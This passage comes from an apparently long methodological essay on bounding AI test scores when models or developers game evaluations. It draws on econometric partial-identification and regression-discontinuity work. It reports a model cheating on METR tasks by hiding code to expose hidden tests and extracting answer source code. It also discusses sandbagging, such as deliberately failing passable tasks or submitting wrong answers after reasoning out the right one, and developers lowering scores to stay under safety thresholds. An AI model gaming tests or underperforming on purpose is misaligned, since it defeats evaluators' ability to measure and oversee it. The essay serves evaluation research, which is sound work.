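Statisticians call data corrupted when errors may depend on the true values in any way, which is the case these bounds cover. They speak of contaminated data when errors strike independently of the true values. For a test, contamination means that the model would have honestly passed the gamed tasks at the same rate as all the others, so $q = C$. Substituting this into the equation and solving for $C$ gives

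$$C = \frac{Q - pw}{1-p}.$$

Only $w$ is still unknown, and letting it run from 1 down to 0 with $p = \lambda$ gives

$$\frac{Q-\lambda}{1-\lambda} \le C \le \frac{Q}{1-\lambda}.$$

In the example, the range is 0.58 to 0.69.

Contamination is a plausible assumption if, for example, the answers to a random tenth of the tasks leaked, because a random leak covers hard and easy tasks alike. The assumption is much less plausible for a model that chooses when to game the test. A sandbagging model deliberately fails only tasks it could have passed, so $q$ is 1, and a model that cheats only when it is stuck has a $q$ close to 0. Corruption is the safer assumption in both cases. Few people who discard flagged attempts would say they are making an assumption, but discarding them relies on the same independence as the contamination bounds.

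Both ranges include the recorded score of 0.62. This always happens, because a limit of "at most 10%" allows for no gaming, and the score alone isn't enough to detect gaming.

The evaluator still has to find a value for $\lambda$, because without a limit on gaming, every capability from 0 to 1 fits the data. Horowitz and Manski cite a robust statistics textbook's estimate that gross errors make up 1% to 10% of routine data. AI evaluators have no such rule of thumb, since measured cheating rates vary widely with the model, the tasks and the instructions, and they aren't gaming rates. It may be easier to ask how large $\lambda$ would have to be to change the verdict. The upper bound reaches 0.65 at $\lambda = 0.03$ (15 attempts) for corrupted data and at about $\lambda = 0.046$ (just over 23 attempts) for contaminated data.

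Horowitz and Manski were criticizing robust statistics, which tries to find a single estimate that bad data won't move very far. They pointed out that its methods also rely on a limit on the share of errors, usually an unstated one, and that even then the data do not determine the true value. They saw no good reason to report a single estimate when the bounds are often easy to compute. Their objection is especially strong for pass/fail tests. A robust method can give less weight to a household income of ten billion dollars because it is so far from the rest, but it can't pick out a false pass this way because false and true passes are both scored as 1.

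Worst-case bounds computed separately for parts of a test can be too loose when combined. Suppose half of the 500 tasks are easy and half are hard, and the model gamed at most 50 attempts overall. All 50 could be on hard tasks, so the pass rate on hard tasks may be off by up to 20 points in either direction, and the same goes for easy tasks. Each range is as narrow as the 50-attempt limit allows, but combining them includes cases that the limit rules out. For example, both rates can't be off by 20 points at once, because that would take 100 gamed attempts.

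### Adding sampling error

The 500 tasks are a sample from the stated set, though the calculations so far have treated them as the whole set. The bounds are therefore estimates. The usual formula for a proportion gives a standard error of about 0.022 for the lower bound of 0.54 and about 0.021 for the upper bound of 0.64.

To allow for this, the evaluator can extend both ends by 1.645 standard errors and still include the true value at least 95% of the time. Extending them by 1.96 standard errors, as in an ordinary 95% confidence interval, gives 0.496 to 0.682, which is a little wider than necessary. Guido Imbens and Manski showed why in a 2004 paper on confidence intervals for partially identified quantities. True capability is one number, and if it is close to the upper bound, it is far from the lower one, so only an error at the upper end could leave it outside the interval. The evaluator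 can therefore allow a 5% chance of error at each end, which corresponds to 1.645 standard errors.

This reasoning fails when the bounds are close together, because the true value is then near both of them. Imbens and Manski therefore let the multiplier $c$ depend on the distance between the bounds, $\Delta$, and the larger of the two standard errors, $s$. It solves

$$\Phi\!\left(c + \frac{\Delta}{s}\right) - \Phi(-c) = 0.95,$$

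where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. If no attempts are suspect, $\Delta$ is 0 and $c$ is the familiar 1.96. With five flagged attempts out of 500, it is about 1.78. With 50, the bounds are more than four standard errors apart, and $c$ is practically 1.645.

| What the evaluator assumes about the 500 attempts | Bounds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
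| 50 flagged, the rest honest | 0.54 to 0.64 | 0.50 to 0.68 |
| 50 flagged, up to 25 more gamed unnoticed | 0.49 to 0.69 | 0.45 to 0.73 |
| At most 10% gamed, nobody knows which, corrupted | 0.52 to 0.72 | 0.48 to 0.76 |
| At most 10% gamed, nobody knows which, contaminated | 0.58 to 0.69 | 0.54 to 0.73 |

Even in the top row, the confidence interval extends past the threshold, so the evaluator who trusted every unflagged attempt was also relying on luck in the sample. Running more tasks would narrow the interval. With about 6,200 attempts and the same pass and flag rates, its upper end would fall to 0.65, but the bounds would still be 10 points apart.

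These intervals assume the 500 results are independent. If the evaluator had run 50 tasks ten times each, attempts at the same task would tend to succeed or fail together, and the intervals should be wider. The intervals also take $\lambda$ and the limit of 25 unnoticed attempts as given, so running more tasks would not make a doubtful limit more reliable.

### Earlier uses in testing

Econometricians have already applied these methods to doubtful test scores in schools. Molinari describes how Dominitz and Sherman, and Kreider and Pepper, extended the bounds of Horowitz and Manski to partly verified data and used them to study school performance when the recorded scores might not be valid for every pupil. An evaluator who has checked only some transcripts by hand faces much the same problem.

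In 2024, Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues used partial identification to evaluate machine-learning classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, without the correct answers. They had only weak labels, such as the output of rough rules or of other models. Their method computes the lowest and highest accuracy that fit those labels. An evaluator who suspects gaming, by contrast, has the correct answers but doubts the ones the model gave.

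Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, apply identified sets to another source of doubt, the choice of scoring rule. They tried to reconstruct published claims from 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, and found enough saved evidence for only 14. AgentDojo, one of the tests they examined, measures how often an attacker can hijack an AI agent. A Gemini model resisted attacks better than GPT-4o-mini under the published scoring rule, but another documented rule reversed their order. A Claude model came first under every rule they considered.

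That result suggests reporting bounds separately for each claim. An evaluator who can't determine a model's score or exact rank may still be sure which model did best, or that a model is below a much higher threshold. Qin and Tong's other finding is less encouraging, because if a developer doesn't keep the individual results, nobody can later recompute a score with the suspect attempts counted differently.

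### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks, and the model kept cheating. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR computed the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
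|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement and used other evidence to judge the model. The 11.3-hour estimate would put Sol about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, while the 270-hour estimate would mean it could do work that takes a person nearly seven working weeks.

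Counting every suspect attempt as a failure gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, and counting every one as a success gives 270 hours. These figures may not be worst-case bounds, because a time horizon comes from a fitted curve. The same method would give worst-case bounds for a pass rate.

Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, describes the calculation in three steps. Researchers record how long each task takes human experts, estimate how the model's chance of success changes with that time, and find the task length at which the chance is 50%. METR uses a logistic curve for the second step. In its simplest form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ hours is

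$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha - \beta \log_2 t)}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the level of the curve and $\beta$ how steeply it falls each time the task length doubles. The chance is 50% when $\log_2 t = \alpha/\beta$, so the time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ hours.

For example, a small invented test has 20 one-hour tasks and 20 eight-hour tasks. A model passes 18 of the short tasks (90%) and 12 of the long ones (60%). With only two task lengths, the curve goes exactly through both pass rates, which gives $\alpha = 2.20$, $\beta = 0.60$ and a time horizon of 12.8 hours.

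If the evaluator changes one of the failed one-hour tasks to a success, the model's time horizon falls to 11.2 hours, even though the model has done strictly better. The extra success raises the short end of the curve while the long end stays where it was, so the curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. In the formula, $\alpha$ rises to 2.94, but $\beta$ rises proportionally more, to 0.85.

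On METR's tasks, an extra success on a short task can lower a model's estimated time horizon when that horizon is near the long end of the suite. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* noticed that, by another reader's calculation, a version of Claude that also succeeded at 15-second tasks would get a lower 50% time horizon. So counting every cheating attempt as a failure may not give the lowest possible horizon, nor counting every one as a success the highest. To get strict bounds, METR would also have to try mixed cases, such as counting the long suspect attempts as successes and the short ones as failures.

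Sol cheated on several informative long tasks, where a success normally lengthens the horizon, so METR's two figures may well be close to the extremes. But the figures depend on METR having found all the cheating and on Sol not having failed any task on purpose.

The small test also helps explain how the estimate could jump from 11 to over 270 hours. In the original example, the model had 18 and 12 passes. If the evaluator counts three flagged failures on eight-hour tasks as successes, the overall pass rate rises from 75% to 82.5%, and the time horizon rises from 12.8 to 64 hours, eight times as long as any task in the test. When a model passes long tasks almost as often as short ones, the curve is nearly flat, so a small change in the results greatly shifts the point where it crosses 50%.

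METR had few long tasks to constrain the curve. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced the suite in January 2026 with 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. It had also revised or removed tasks that were easy to game, but some evidently remained.

Discarding the cheating attempts made this worse because it left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks. In the 500-attempt example, discarding meant assuming that the flagged tasks were like the unflagged ones. Here, some of the hardest tasks had no unflagged attempts to compare with, so METR had to use the curve to extrapolate from shorter tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

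METR computes its confidence intervals by resampling the task families, tasks and runs and refitting the curve each time. Each interval therefore reflects sampling variation under one way of treating the cheating. None of them covers the uncertainty about which treatment is right, and averaging the three estimates wouldn't either.

Time horizons also depend on assumptions unrelated to gaming. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the confidence intervals widen by 14% once they include the uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions the assumption that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. With a more flexible curve, difficulty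 hardly changes across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. These problems are real, but the treatment of cheating changed Sol's estimate by a factor of more than 20.

### How METR measures now

METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This should help with the flat curve, since fewer estimates will lie beyond the longest task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at the skills used in AI research, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure.

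The update also includes tasks that need more judgement, according to Newsroom America. In one, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score the designs. The researchers found none of the designs useful, though the newest models came closer than those of a year earlier. An evaluator can still compute worst-case bounds for such scores if the scale has a minimum and a maximum. It is harder to estimate what an honest result would have been, because a model can impress a human judge without breaking any rule.

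To evaluate individual models before release, METR has relied on a handful of tasks and information from the developer. It had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks (METR, 2026). One was a speedrun, in which the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model as much as possible. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026), METR found a substantial improvement on checkable tasks, based mainly on the speedrun, a questionnaire Anthropic filled in, and an interview with a researcher.

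A speedrun is scored by training time, which has no natural upper limit, so the bounds for pass rates don't carry over directly. Suppose an evaluator records the training times from 100 runs and assumes that the model gamed at most ten of them. The honest times for those ten could be arbitrarily long, so without further assumptions the average honest time has no upper bound. The honest median is bounded, by a result of Horowitz and Manski. It lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the recorded times if the data are corrupted, and between the 45th and 55th if they are contaminated. An evaluator who expects some gaming on such a task should therefore plan to report the median.

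## Bounds for manipulated scores at a cutoff

Worst-case bounds for a single test require the evaluator to assume a limit on gaming. When many people or models face the same cutoff, the evaluator can sometimes estimate how much gaming there was from the excess of scores just on the favourable side. Economists have worked on this problem for nearly two decades, mostly with exam scores, elections and benefit rules, and some of their bounds use the size of this excess instead of an assumed limit.

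### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

Suppose a university gives a scholarship to every applicant who scores at least 60 in an exam, and an economist wants to know whether the money raises later earnings. The economist can use a regression discontinuity design, which compares students who scored 60 with students who scored 59. These students should be almost equally able, so a gap in their earnings estimates the effect of the scholarship on students near the cutoff. Comparing all scholarship holders with everyone else would mix the effect of the money with that of ability, because the holders did better in the exam.

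The comparison is unreliable if people can choose their side of the cutoff. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, gives the example of a doctor who randomly assigns heart patients to two waiting rooms, planning to give everyone in room A a drug and everyone in room B a placebo. Some patients learn of the plan and move to room A. The two groups are then no longer comparable, but the doctor might notice that room A is crowded.

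McCrary's density test looks for the same crowding in scores. The researcher draws a histogram in which no bar straddles the cutoff $c$ and fits a smooth curve to the bars on each side separately. Let $f(c^-)$ and $f(c^+)$ be the heights of the two curves where they reach the cutoff from below and from above. The test asks whether

$$\ln f(c^+) - \ln f(c^-)$$

is further from zero than chance would explain. McCrary tried it on elections to the US House of Representatives, where he expected no manipulation, and found no jump in the Democratic vote share at 50%. He found strong evidence of a jump in roll-call votes inside the House, where members can make deals and check that others keep them. Economists usually cite the journal version, McCrary (2008).

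The test can miss manipulation that biases the comparison and flag manipulation that doesn't. In another of McCrary's examples, summer school helps half of the pupils and harms the other half, and teachers know which. They fail some pupils who barely passed and would benefit, and pass equally many who barely failed and would be harmed. The number of pupils on each side of the cutoff stays the same, so the test finds nothing, but summer school appears to help even though its average effect is zero. If teachers instead gave bonus points to a random selection of those who barely failed, the test would detect a jump even though the comparison was still fair.

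### Partial control of a score

David Lee showed in a 2008 paper on House elections that people can influence their scores a good deal without invalidating the comparison at the cutoff, as long as they can't control them precisely. Students may study harder because of the scholarship, but luck on the day still decides whether one of them gets 59 or 60. If every type of student near the cutoff is as likely to land just above it as just below, the scholarship is in effect assigned at random among them.

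A developer can rarely hit an exact score, but this does not make AI test scores safe for an evaluator in the way it would for an economist. The economist wants to know the effect of crossing the cutoff, while the evaluator wants to know how capable a model with a given score is.

Suppose a government buyer approves every model that scores at least 70% on a public benchmark. To get approved, every developer trains its model on similar tasks, which adds between 5 and 15 points to the score, and no developer can predict the exact gain. Whether a model gets 69% or 71% is then a matter of chance, so the buyer can fairly compare what happens later to approved and rejected models near the cutoff. Scores also don't bunch at the cutoff, so the density test detects nothing. But a model that scored 70% would have scored between 55% and 65% without the cutoff. Because the training raised every model's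 score, comparing models near 70% with one another cannot show how large the increase was.

The latent score is the score the test would have recorded if nobody had responded to the threshold. McCrary defines manipulation as any difference between the recorded score and the latent score. Even an evaluator who knew the latent score might not know the model's true capability, because some gaming is not a response to the threshold. For example, a model that looks up answers whenever it can would do so without a threshold too.

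### Using the pile-up to compute bounds

Gerard, Rokkanen and Rothe (2020), in *Bounds on treatment effects in regression discontinuity designs*, found a way to keep using the comparison when some people do control their side of the cutoff. They divide the cases near the cutoff into manipulators, who always end up on the favourable side, and non-manipulators, whose side depends on luck. Nobody can tell which group a particular case belongs to, but the counts reveal how large the groups are. Everyone just below the cutoff is a non-manipulator. Equally many non-manipulators should be just above it, and the rest of the cases there are manipulators. Their share of the cases just above is therefore

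$$\tau = \frac{f(c^+) - f(c^-)}{f(c^+)} = 1 - \frac{f(c^-)}{f(c^+)}.$$

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 120 models scored just above the buyer's cutoff and 90 just below, in equally wide bands. Then $\tau = 1 - 90/120 = 0.25$, so 30 of the 120 models have manipulated scores.

A year later, an auditor checks the security of all these models. Approval may have affected the results, since the developers of approved models had more revenue to spend on fixing flaws. Of the 120 models just above the cutoff, 72 pass the audit, a rate of 0.60. If all 30 manipulators are among those that passed, only 42 of the 90 non-manipulators passed, or 0.47. If all 30 manipulators failed, 72 of the 90 non-manipulators passed, or 0.80. For any pass rate $\mu$ just above the cutoff, the pass rate $\mu_0$ of the non-manipulators there satisfies

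$$\frac{\mu - \tau}{1-\tau} \le \mu_0 \le \frac{\mu}{1-\tau},$$

cut off at 0 and 1.

These are Horowitz and Manski's bounds for contaminated data, except that $\tau$, which is calculated from the counts on each side of the cutoff, replaces the assumed $\lambda$. If the outcome is an amount, such as revenue, the researcher finds the bounds by what economists call trimming. Removing the highest 25% of the values just above the cutoff and averaging the rest gives the lower bound, and removing the lowest 25% instead gives the upper bound.

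To find the effect of approval, the buyer subtracts the pass rate just below the cutoff from the pass rate just above it. Suppose 36 of the 90 rejected models passed the audit, a pass rate of 0.40. If the buyer ignores manipulation, approval appears to raise the pass rate by 20 points. If the buyer accounts for manipulation, the effect on non-manipulators is between 7 and 40 points, so, ignoring sampling error, approval helped them.

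A manipulator is a model that would be above the cutoff whatever its honest score, so some of the 30 manipulators may have honest scores. Suppose honest scores would have put 105 models on each side of the cutoff, including 15 on each side whose developers would do anything to get approved. Those developers move their 15 failing models above the cutoff, which leaves 120 models above and 90 below. All 30 of their models count as manipulators, including the 15 that passed honestly.

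An evaluator will usually care more about the manipulators than about everyone else, but the bounds provide no useful information about them. In the example, the manipulators' pass rate in the audit could be anything from 0 to 1. Gerard and colleagues count it as an advantage that they don't have to assume a "true" score for anyone, but this also means their bounds do not recover one.

They do show how to learn about the manipulators from characteristics that crossing the cutoff could not have changed. To study capability this way, an auditor could keep a copy of every model as it was on the day of the benchmark and later run the copies on a second, secret test. Approval cannot have altered the copies, so non-manipulators should do equally well on both sides of the cutoff. Suppose 45 of the 90 copies just below the cutoff pass the second test. About 45 of the 90 non-manipulators just above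 it should then pass too. If 54 of all 120 copies just above it pass, about nine of the 30 manipulators did, or 30% compared with 50% for the others. The auditor still can't tell which 30 models are the manipulators, and the calculation fails if developers have gamed the second test too.

### How many models the method needs

With 120 models above the cutoff and 90 below, the jump is barely statistically significant. A rough 95% confidence interval for $\tau$ runs from 0.01 to 0.43. If $\tau$ is 0.43, the pass rate of non-manipulators could be anywhere from 0.30 to 1, a much wider range than 0.47 to 0.80.

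With 12 models above the cutoff and 9 below, the estimate of $\tau$ would still be 0.25, but the density test would find no significant jump. The counts would be consistent with a true ratio of models above to models below anywhere from about 0.6 to 3.2. A developer's or regulator's report that the scores passed the test would therefore be very weak evidence of honesty.

Economists often make this mistake with much larger samples. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, reanalysed 45 tests from 36 publications and checked whether each could rule out a 50% upward jump at the cutoff. A jump that large would mean that a third of the cases just above the cutoff were manipulated. More than 44% of the tests could not rule it out, and the average estimated jump was 26%. Fitzgerald recommends that researchers first decide how large a jump is negligible, then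 test whether the data can rule out a larger one.

Gerard and colleagues suggest using their bounds whether or not the density test finds a jump. Their data on unemployment insurance in Brazil included enough cases to measure a small one. Workers who had drawn benefits after losing a job could draw them again only if at least 16 months had passed between that layoff and the next. A worker close to the limit might ask an employer to postpone a layoff, or to report a resignation as a layoff. From data on 169,575 workers within 50 days of the limit, the researchers estimated that manipulators made up 6.4% of those who had just become eligible.

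| Effect of eligibility on time without a formal job | Ignoring manipulation | Bounds for non-manipulators |
|---|---|---|
| Average, over the first 6 months | 29.4 days | 26.4 to 38.7 days |
| Average, over the first 24 months | 61.9 days | 31.4 to 80.9 days |
| Median, over the first 24 months | 86 days | 75 to 98 days |

Even a 6.4% share of manipulators makes the 24-month average quite uncertain. About 15% of workers still had no formal job after two years, and the average depends heavily on how many of them were manipulators. The median is less sensitive to extreme cases. A pass/fail result can't have extreme values, but the audit bounds are still wide because the share of manipulators is much larger there.

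Dorn and Yap (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators*, limit how strongly manipulation can be related to the outcome, which is a compromise between ignoring manipulation and assuming the worst. For the audit, the buyer might assume that the manipulators' pass rate is between half and twice the non-manipulators' pass rate, and that the same is true of their failure rates. The non-manipulators' pass rate would then be between 0.54 and 0.68, instead of between 0.47 and 0.80.

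Dorn and Yap applied this method to Bavarian towns, which get a larger council when their population passes a cutoff. About 11% of the towns just above the cutoff appeared to have manipulated their population figures, and the worst-case bounds on how a larger council affects spending were too wide to be useful. The estimated effect could be zero only if unobserved factors changed the odds of manipulation by a factor of at least 2.71, though a factor of 2.1 was enough for the confidence interval to include zero. Someone who knows the towns can at least argue about whether factors of that size are plausible.

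### Retaking a test only after failing

*Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Ishihara and Sawada, 2020) shows that letting students retake a failed exam can spoil the comparison between those just above and just below the cutoff, even though students don't control their final scores precisely. By Lee's reasoning, that lack of precise control should make retakes harmless. But retakes move some students from below the cutoff to above it and none in the other direction. The students who remain just below are those who didn't bother to retake the exam or weren't allowed to, and they may differ from the students just above.

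Ishihara and Sawada call a decision to manipulate precise if it depends on which side of the cutoff the latent score lies. Precise control means being able to choose which side the recorded score lands on. A teacher who lifts failing pupils exactly to the pass mark makes a precise decision and has precise control. The bounds of Gerard and colleagues allow for precise control but not for precise decisions, because people who retake an exam don't always end up above the cutoff and aren't equally common on both sides of it.

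A developer can do much the same with elicitation. Suppose a safety threshold is 65%, and the developer tests a model in rounds, improving the prompts and tools each time. If the model scores 40%, the developer runs another round, because the score is unlikely to cross the threshold. If it scores 62%, the developer stops, because another round might raise the score to 66%. Unlike the student, the developer benefits from stopping rather than continuing. The developer can't choose the exact score and may run every round honestly, but the 62% still reflects the decision to stop as well as what the model can do.

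Selectively repeating a test works in the other direction. If a model would exceed the threshold in 60% of independent runs, a single run will score below it 40% of the time. A developer who repeats the test after every high score, up to three runs in all, and reports the first low one has a 78% chance of reporting a score below the threshold. Fixing the number of rounds before anyone sees a score would prevent both tactics.

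People can also make a precise decision to drop out of the data. Ishihara and Sawada reanalysed a study of whether attending a better secondary school in Romania improves students' results in the school-leaving exam. A central computer system allocated places, so hardly anyone could have manipulated the entrance score. But students who missed the better school were sometimes less likely to take the leaving exam, and the researchers had no results for those who didn't take it.

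The imbalance in student numbers at the cutoff hardly mattered among the most selective schools, where there were 0.987 times as many observed students just below the cutoff as just above. Attending the better school raised the chance of a result above the median by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with bounds of 0.5 to 2.8. In towns with only two schools, the ratio was 0.691. The estimated effect was 8.2 points, but the bounds ran from −21.2 to 23.4, so the better school might have reduced the chance of a result above the median.

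AI developers can drop out just as easily, by not releasing a model or, as on Chatbot Arena, by keeping the scores of some versions private. A researcher who studied only the published scores might find a gap below a prestigious rank and mistake it for evidence of inflated scores, when developers had withheld the models or scores that would have filled it.

Ishihara and Sawada derive bounds that cover precise decisions as well as precise control. For the buyer's 210 models, the effect of approval would be between 5 and 40 points instead of between 7 and 40, although the average is for a slightly different group of models. The density ratio now gives only an upper limit on the share of manipulators instead of the exact share.

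The bounds assume that everyone who manipulates precisely wants to be on the same side of the cutoff. That is reasonable for a scholarship, but may not be for an AI test. A high score on a cybersecurity test may attract customers but also oblige the developer to add safeguards. If ten developers push their models' scores over a threshold while ten others hold theirs below it, the counts on each side stay the same, as in McCrary's summer school example. The density test would not detect the manipulation, and the bounds would wrongly shrink to a single number.

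### What a score at the cutoff implies

Ishihara and Sawada illustrate precise control with an example from earlier work on grading, in which a teacher can raise a pupil's score but loses something by doing so. The model also shows how far the latent score can be from a recorded score at the cutoff, which their bounds leave open.

Let $R^*$ be the pupil's latent score, $R$ the score the teacher records, and $c$ the pass mark. The teacher values a pass at $\beta$ and pays a cost of $\kappa$ for every point of change, in effort, guilt or risk of discovery. The teacher chooses $R$ to maximise

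$$\beta \cdot 1\{R \ge c\} - \kappa\,|R - R^*|,$$

where $1\{R \ge c\}$ equals 1 if the pupil passes and 0 otherwise.

If the pupil has already passed, changing the score costs something and gains nothing. If the pupil has failed, the cheapest way to a pass is to raise the score exactly to $c$, which costs $\kappa(c - R^*)$. The teacher does this if the pass is worth at least as much, so if $\beta \ge \kappa(c - R^*)$. (The paper prints the difference the other way round, which would have the teacher pass every failing pupil.) Rearranging gives $R^* \ge c - \beta/\kappa$. A pupil with a recorded score of exactly $c$ therefore has a latent score in the range

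$$c - \frac{\beta}{\kappa} \le R^* \le c.$$

If the pass mark is 60, and the teacher gains 10 from a pass and loses 2 for each point added, the latent score behind a recorded 60 is between 55 and 60. In this model, every other recorded score equals the latent score. If the teacher values some pupils' passes more than others', the largest $\beta$ (the value of a pass to the teacher) sets the lower limit.

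A developer who wants to stay below a safety threshold $c$ has a reason to lower the score instead. Staying below is worth $\beta$, and lowering the score costs $\kappa$ per point. If the latent score $R^*$ is below $c$, no manipulation is needed. If it is at or above $c$, getting the score just under the threshold costs about $\kappa(R^* - c)$, and the developer does so if that is no more than $\beta$. When the recorded score is just under $c$, the latent score is therefore between the recorded score and $c + \beta/\kappa$.

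Suppose the threshold is 65%, avoiding the safeguards is worth $6 million to the developer, and each point of manipulation costs $1 million. The developer could lower the score by up to six points without losing money, so a model that scores just under 65% could have a latent score as high as 71%.

Developers who can't hit a score exactly would aim lower to be safe. If the final score can land up to two points above or below the target, the developer might aim for 63%, and any recorded score from 61% to 65% would be suspect. Because aiming lower has a greater downside, manipulation would be worthwhile only up to a latent score of 69%.

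The weak point of this calculation is $\kappa$, the cost per point of manipulation. It is positive for a teacher who raises a mark, but a developer who lowers a score by doing less elicitation saves money. Unless the developer also risks being found out, $\kappa$ may be zero or negative, in which case the upper limit on the latent score is 100%. The benefit $\beta$ can also be very large if crossing the threshold would halt development. Outsiders can't observe $\kappa$ or $\beta$ directly, so the range is only as credible as their estimate of the ratio.

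### When the threshold changes the thing it measures

In the teacher's case, manipulating the score doesn't change how much the pupil knows. But people may also respond to a threshold by learning more or less. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (Imai, Nishida and Okamoto, 2026) separates the effect of getting a reward from the effect of having to compete for it.

The data come from an experiment in Malawi. In 2015, researchers randomly offered some students an award of about $9.70 for finishing in the top 15% of a final exam, while a control group got no offer. All the students took another test the following year. Comparing students just above and just below the cutoff gives the effect of receiving the award, but not the effect of competing for it, because everyone in that comparison faced the same competition.

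To measure that, Imai and colleagues compared students who narrowly missed the award with control students who had the same rank within the control group. This works if the competition doesn't change students' ranks, so that a student at the 89th percentile with the award on offer would also have been there without it. Randomly assigning the offer doesn't guarantee this, because no student can be observed both with and without the offer.

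For sixth-grade students near the cutoff, receiving the award raised the later test score by about 0.42 on the study's scale. Having to compete lowered it by 1.07 to 1.11, depending on how wide a band of scores the researchers used. The total effect was −0.66 to −0.69. The award may have discouraged students who thought the top 15% was out of reach, and an earlier analysis of the experiment found that motivation fell except among students who started out strong.

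The evidence for harm overall is weaker than these estimates suggest, because the confidence interval for the total effect includes zero. The negative effect of competing is statistically significant with both bands, but the positive effect of receiving the award is significant with only one. The effect of competing is also negative under a weaker assumption, with bounds of −1.50 and −1.07. This assumption allows individual students to change rank, provided that those at the cutoff keep the same rank on average and that their old rank adds no information about their later score.

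AI developers can also respond to a threshold in ways that change true capability. A developer who wants to stay below a biological weapons threshold might remove dangerous papers from the training data. If this makes the model less able to help with weapons, the lower score is accurate, and the developer has done what a safety framework is supposed to encourage. The latent score, which is the score there would have been without the threshold, would then belong to a more dangerous model that the developer never built. An evaluator needs the actual model's true capability, and would overstate the danger by "correcting" its score to the latent one.

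Repeating the Malawi analysis for AI would be difficult because no regulator assigns safety thresholds at random. Imai and colleagues suggest that year-to-year changes in a cutoff can sometimes replace random assignment if successive groups are otherwise alike. Successive generations of AI models don't meet this condition, since newer models are usually much more capable.

### A population of models and a single model

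These methods can work for AI when many developers submit models to the same test with the same cutoff, and failed submissions stay in the data. A public leaderboard or a government's list of approved models might meet those conditions. A researcher could estimate how many models passed because of manipulation and whether approval makes models safer. With stored copies of the models and a secret second test, the researcher could also estimate how capable the models with manipulated scores are on average.

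Safety thresholds rarely produce such data, because the few developers with published frameworks set their own thresholds and choose their own tests. Only a handful of models may ever come close to any one cutoff, and some of those will be successive versions from the same developer.

A single model has only one recorded score, which can't form a pile-up. If a model scores 64.8% and the threshold is 65%, an evaluator may well be suspicious, but some models that haven't manipulated their scores will also score 64.8%. Even if the evaluator had a large comparison group in which 25% of the models just under the threshold were manipulators, assigning this model a 25% chance of being one would be a guess, and the figure wouldn't show how much higher its latent score was. The cost-per-point model gives a range for a single model only if the evaluator can defend a value for $\beta/\kappa$. Otherwise,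 the evaluator has to test the AI model again.

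## Choosing assumptions that narrow the interval

If an evaluator has only one model and the bounds are too wide for a verdict, they can test the model again or assume more about it. Molinari distinguishes refutable assumptions, which data could contradict, from non-refutable ones. A refutable assumption is safer because the evaluator may find out that it is wrong. Molinari also quotes a 1950 warning by Koopmans and Reiersøl against choosing assumptions merely because they produce an answer. The temptation to do so is worse at a safety threshold, because everyone can see which assumption would put the model on the convenient side of it.

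### Gaming in one direction only

In the 500-attempt example, reviewers flagged 50 attempts, and the evaluator allowed for 25 more that the model had gamed unnoticed. The bounds were 0.49 and 0.69, on either side of the 0.65 threshold. If the evaluator assumes that all the unnoticed gaming raised the score, correcting for it can only lower the estimate. The upper bound then returns to 0.64, and the range of 0.49 to 0.64 puts the model below the threshold. If all the unnoticed gaming lowered the score, the range is 0.54 to 0.69, which still includes the threshold, so the evaluator can't tell whether the model is below it.

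Assuming that all gaming moves scores in the same direction helps even an evaluator who has only a recorded score $Q$ and doesn't know how much gaming there was. If all gaming raises scores, then the true capability $C$ satisfies $C \le Q$, and if it all lowers them, then $C \ge Q$.

On a leaderboard, the incentives make it reasonable to assume that gaming only inflates scores, unless an outside tester's poor set-up may have lowered them. On a safety test, the incentives make it more plausible that capability is being concealed. But models also cheat on safety tests, so an evaluator should close the loopholes before assuming that all remaining gaming is concealment. The incentives don't support assuming that nobody concealed anything, which is the assumption that would clear the model.

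One confirmed case in the other direction refutes the assumption. For example, a reviewer might find a failed attempt where the model worked out the right answer in its reasoning and then submitted a wrong one. Failing to find such a case is much weaker evidence for it, because the model can do this without writing its reasoning down.

### A ceiling on the gaming rate

The evaluator could instead assume that the model gamed at most a share $\lambda$ of the attempts. Without flags, this gives the bounds $Q - \lambda$ and $Q + \lambda$. Any particular $\lambda$ is hard to defend, so the breakdown point is often more useful.

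Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, extend breakdown points to several doubtful assumptions at once. Their breakdown frontier is the boundary between the combinations of assumptions that support a conclusion and those that leave it open. In the example, the evaluator doubts two things: the share $q$ of the flagged tasks that the model could have passed honestly, and the share $u$ of all attempts that were unnoticed concealed passes. The model is certainly below the threshold if

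$$0.54 + 0.10q + u < 0.65.$$

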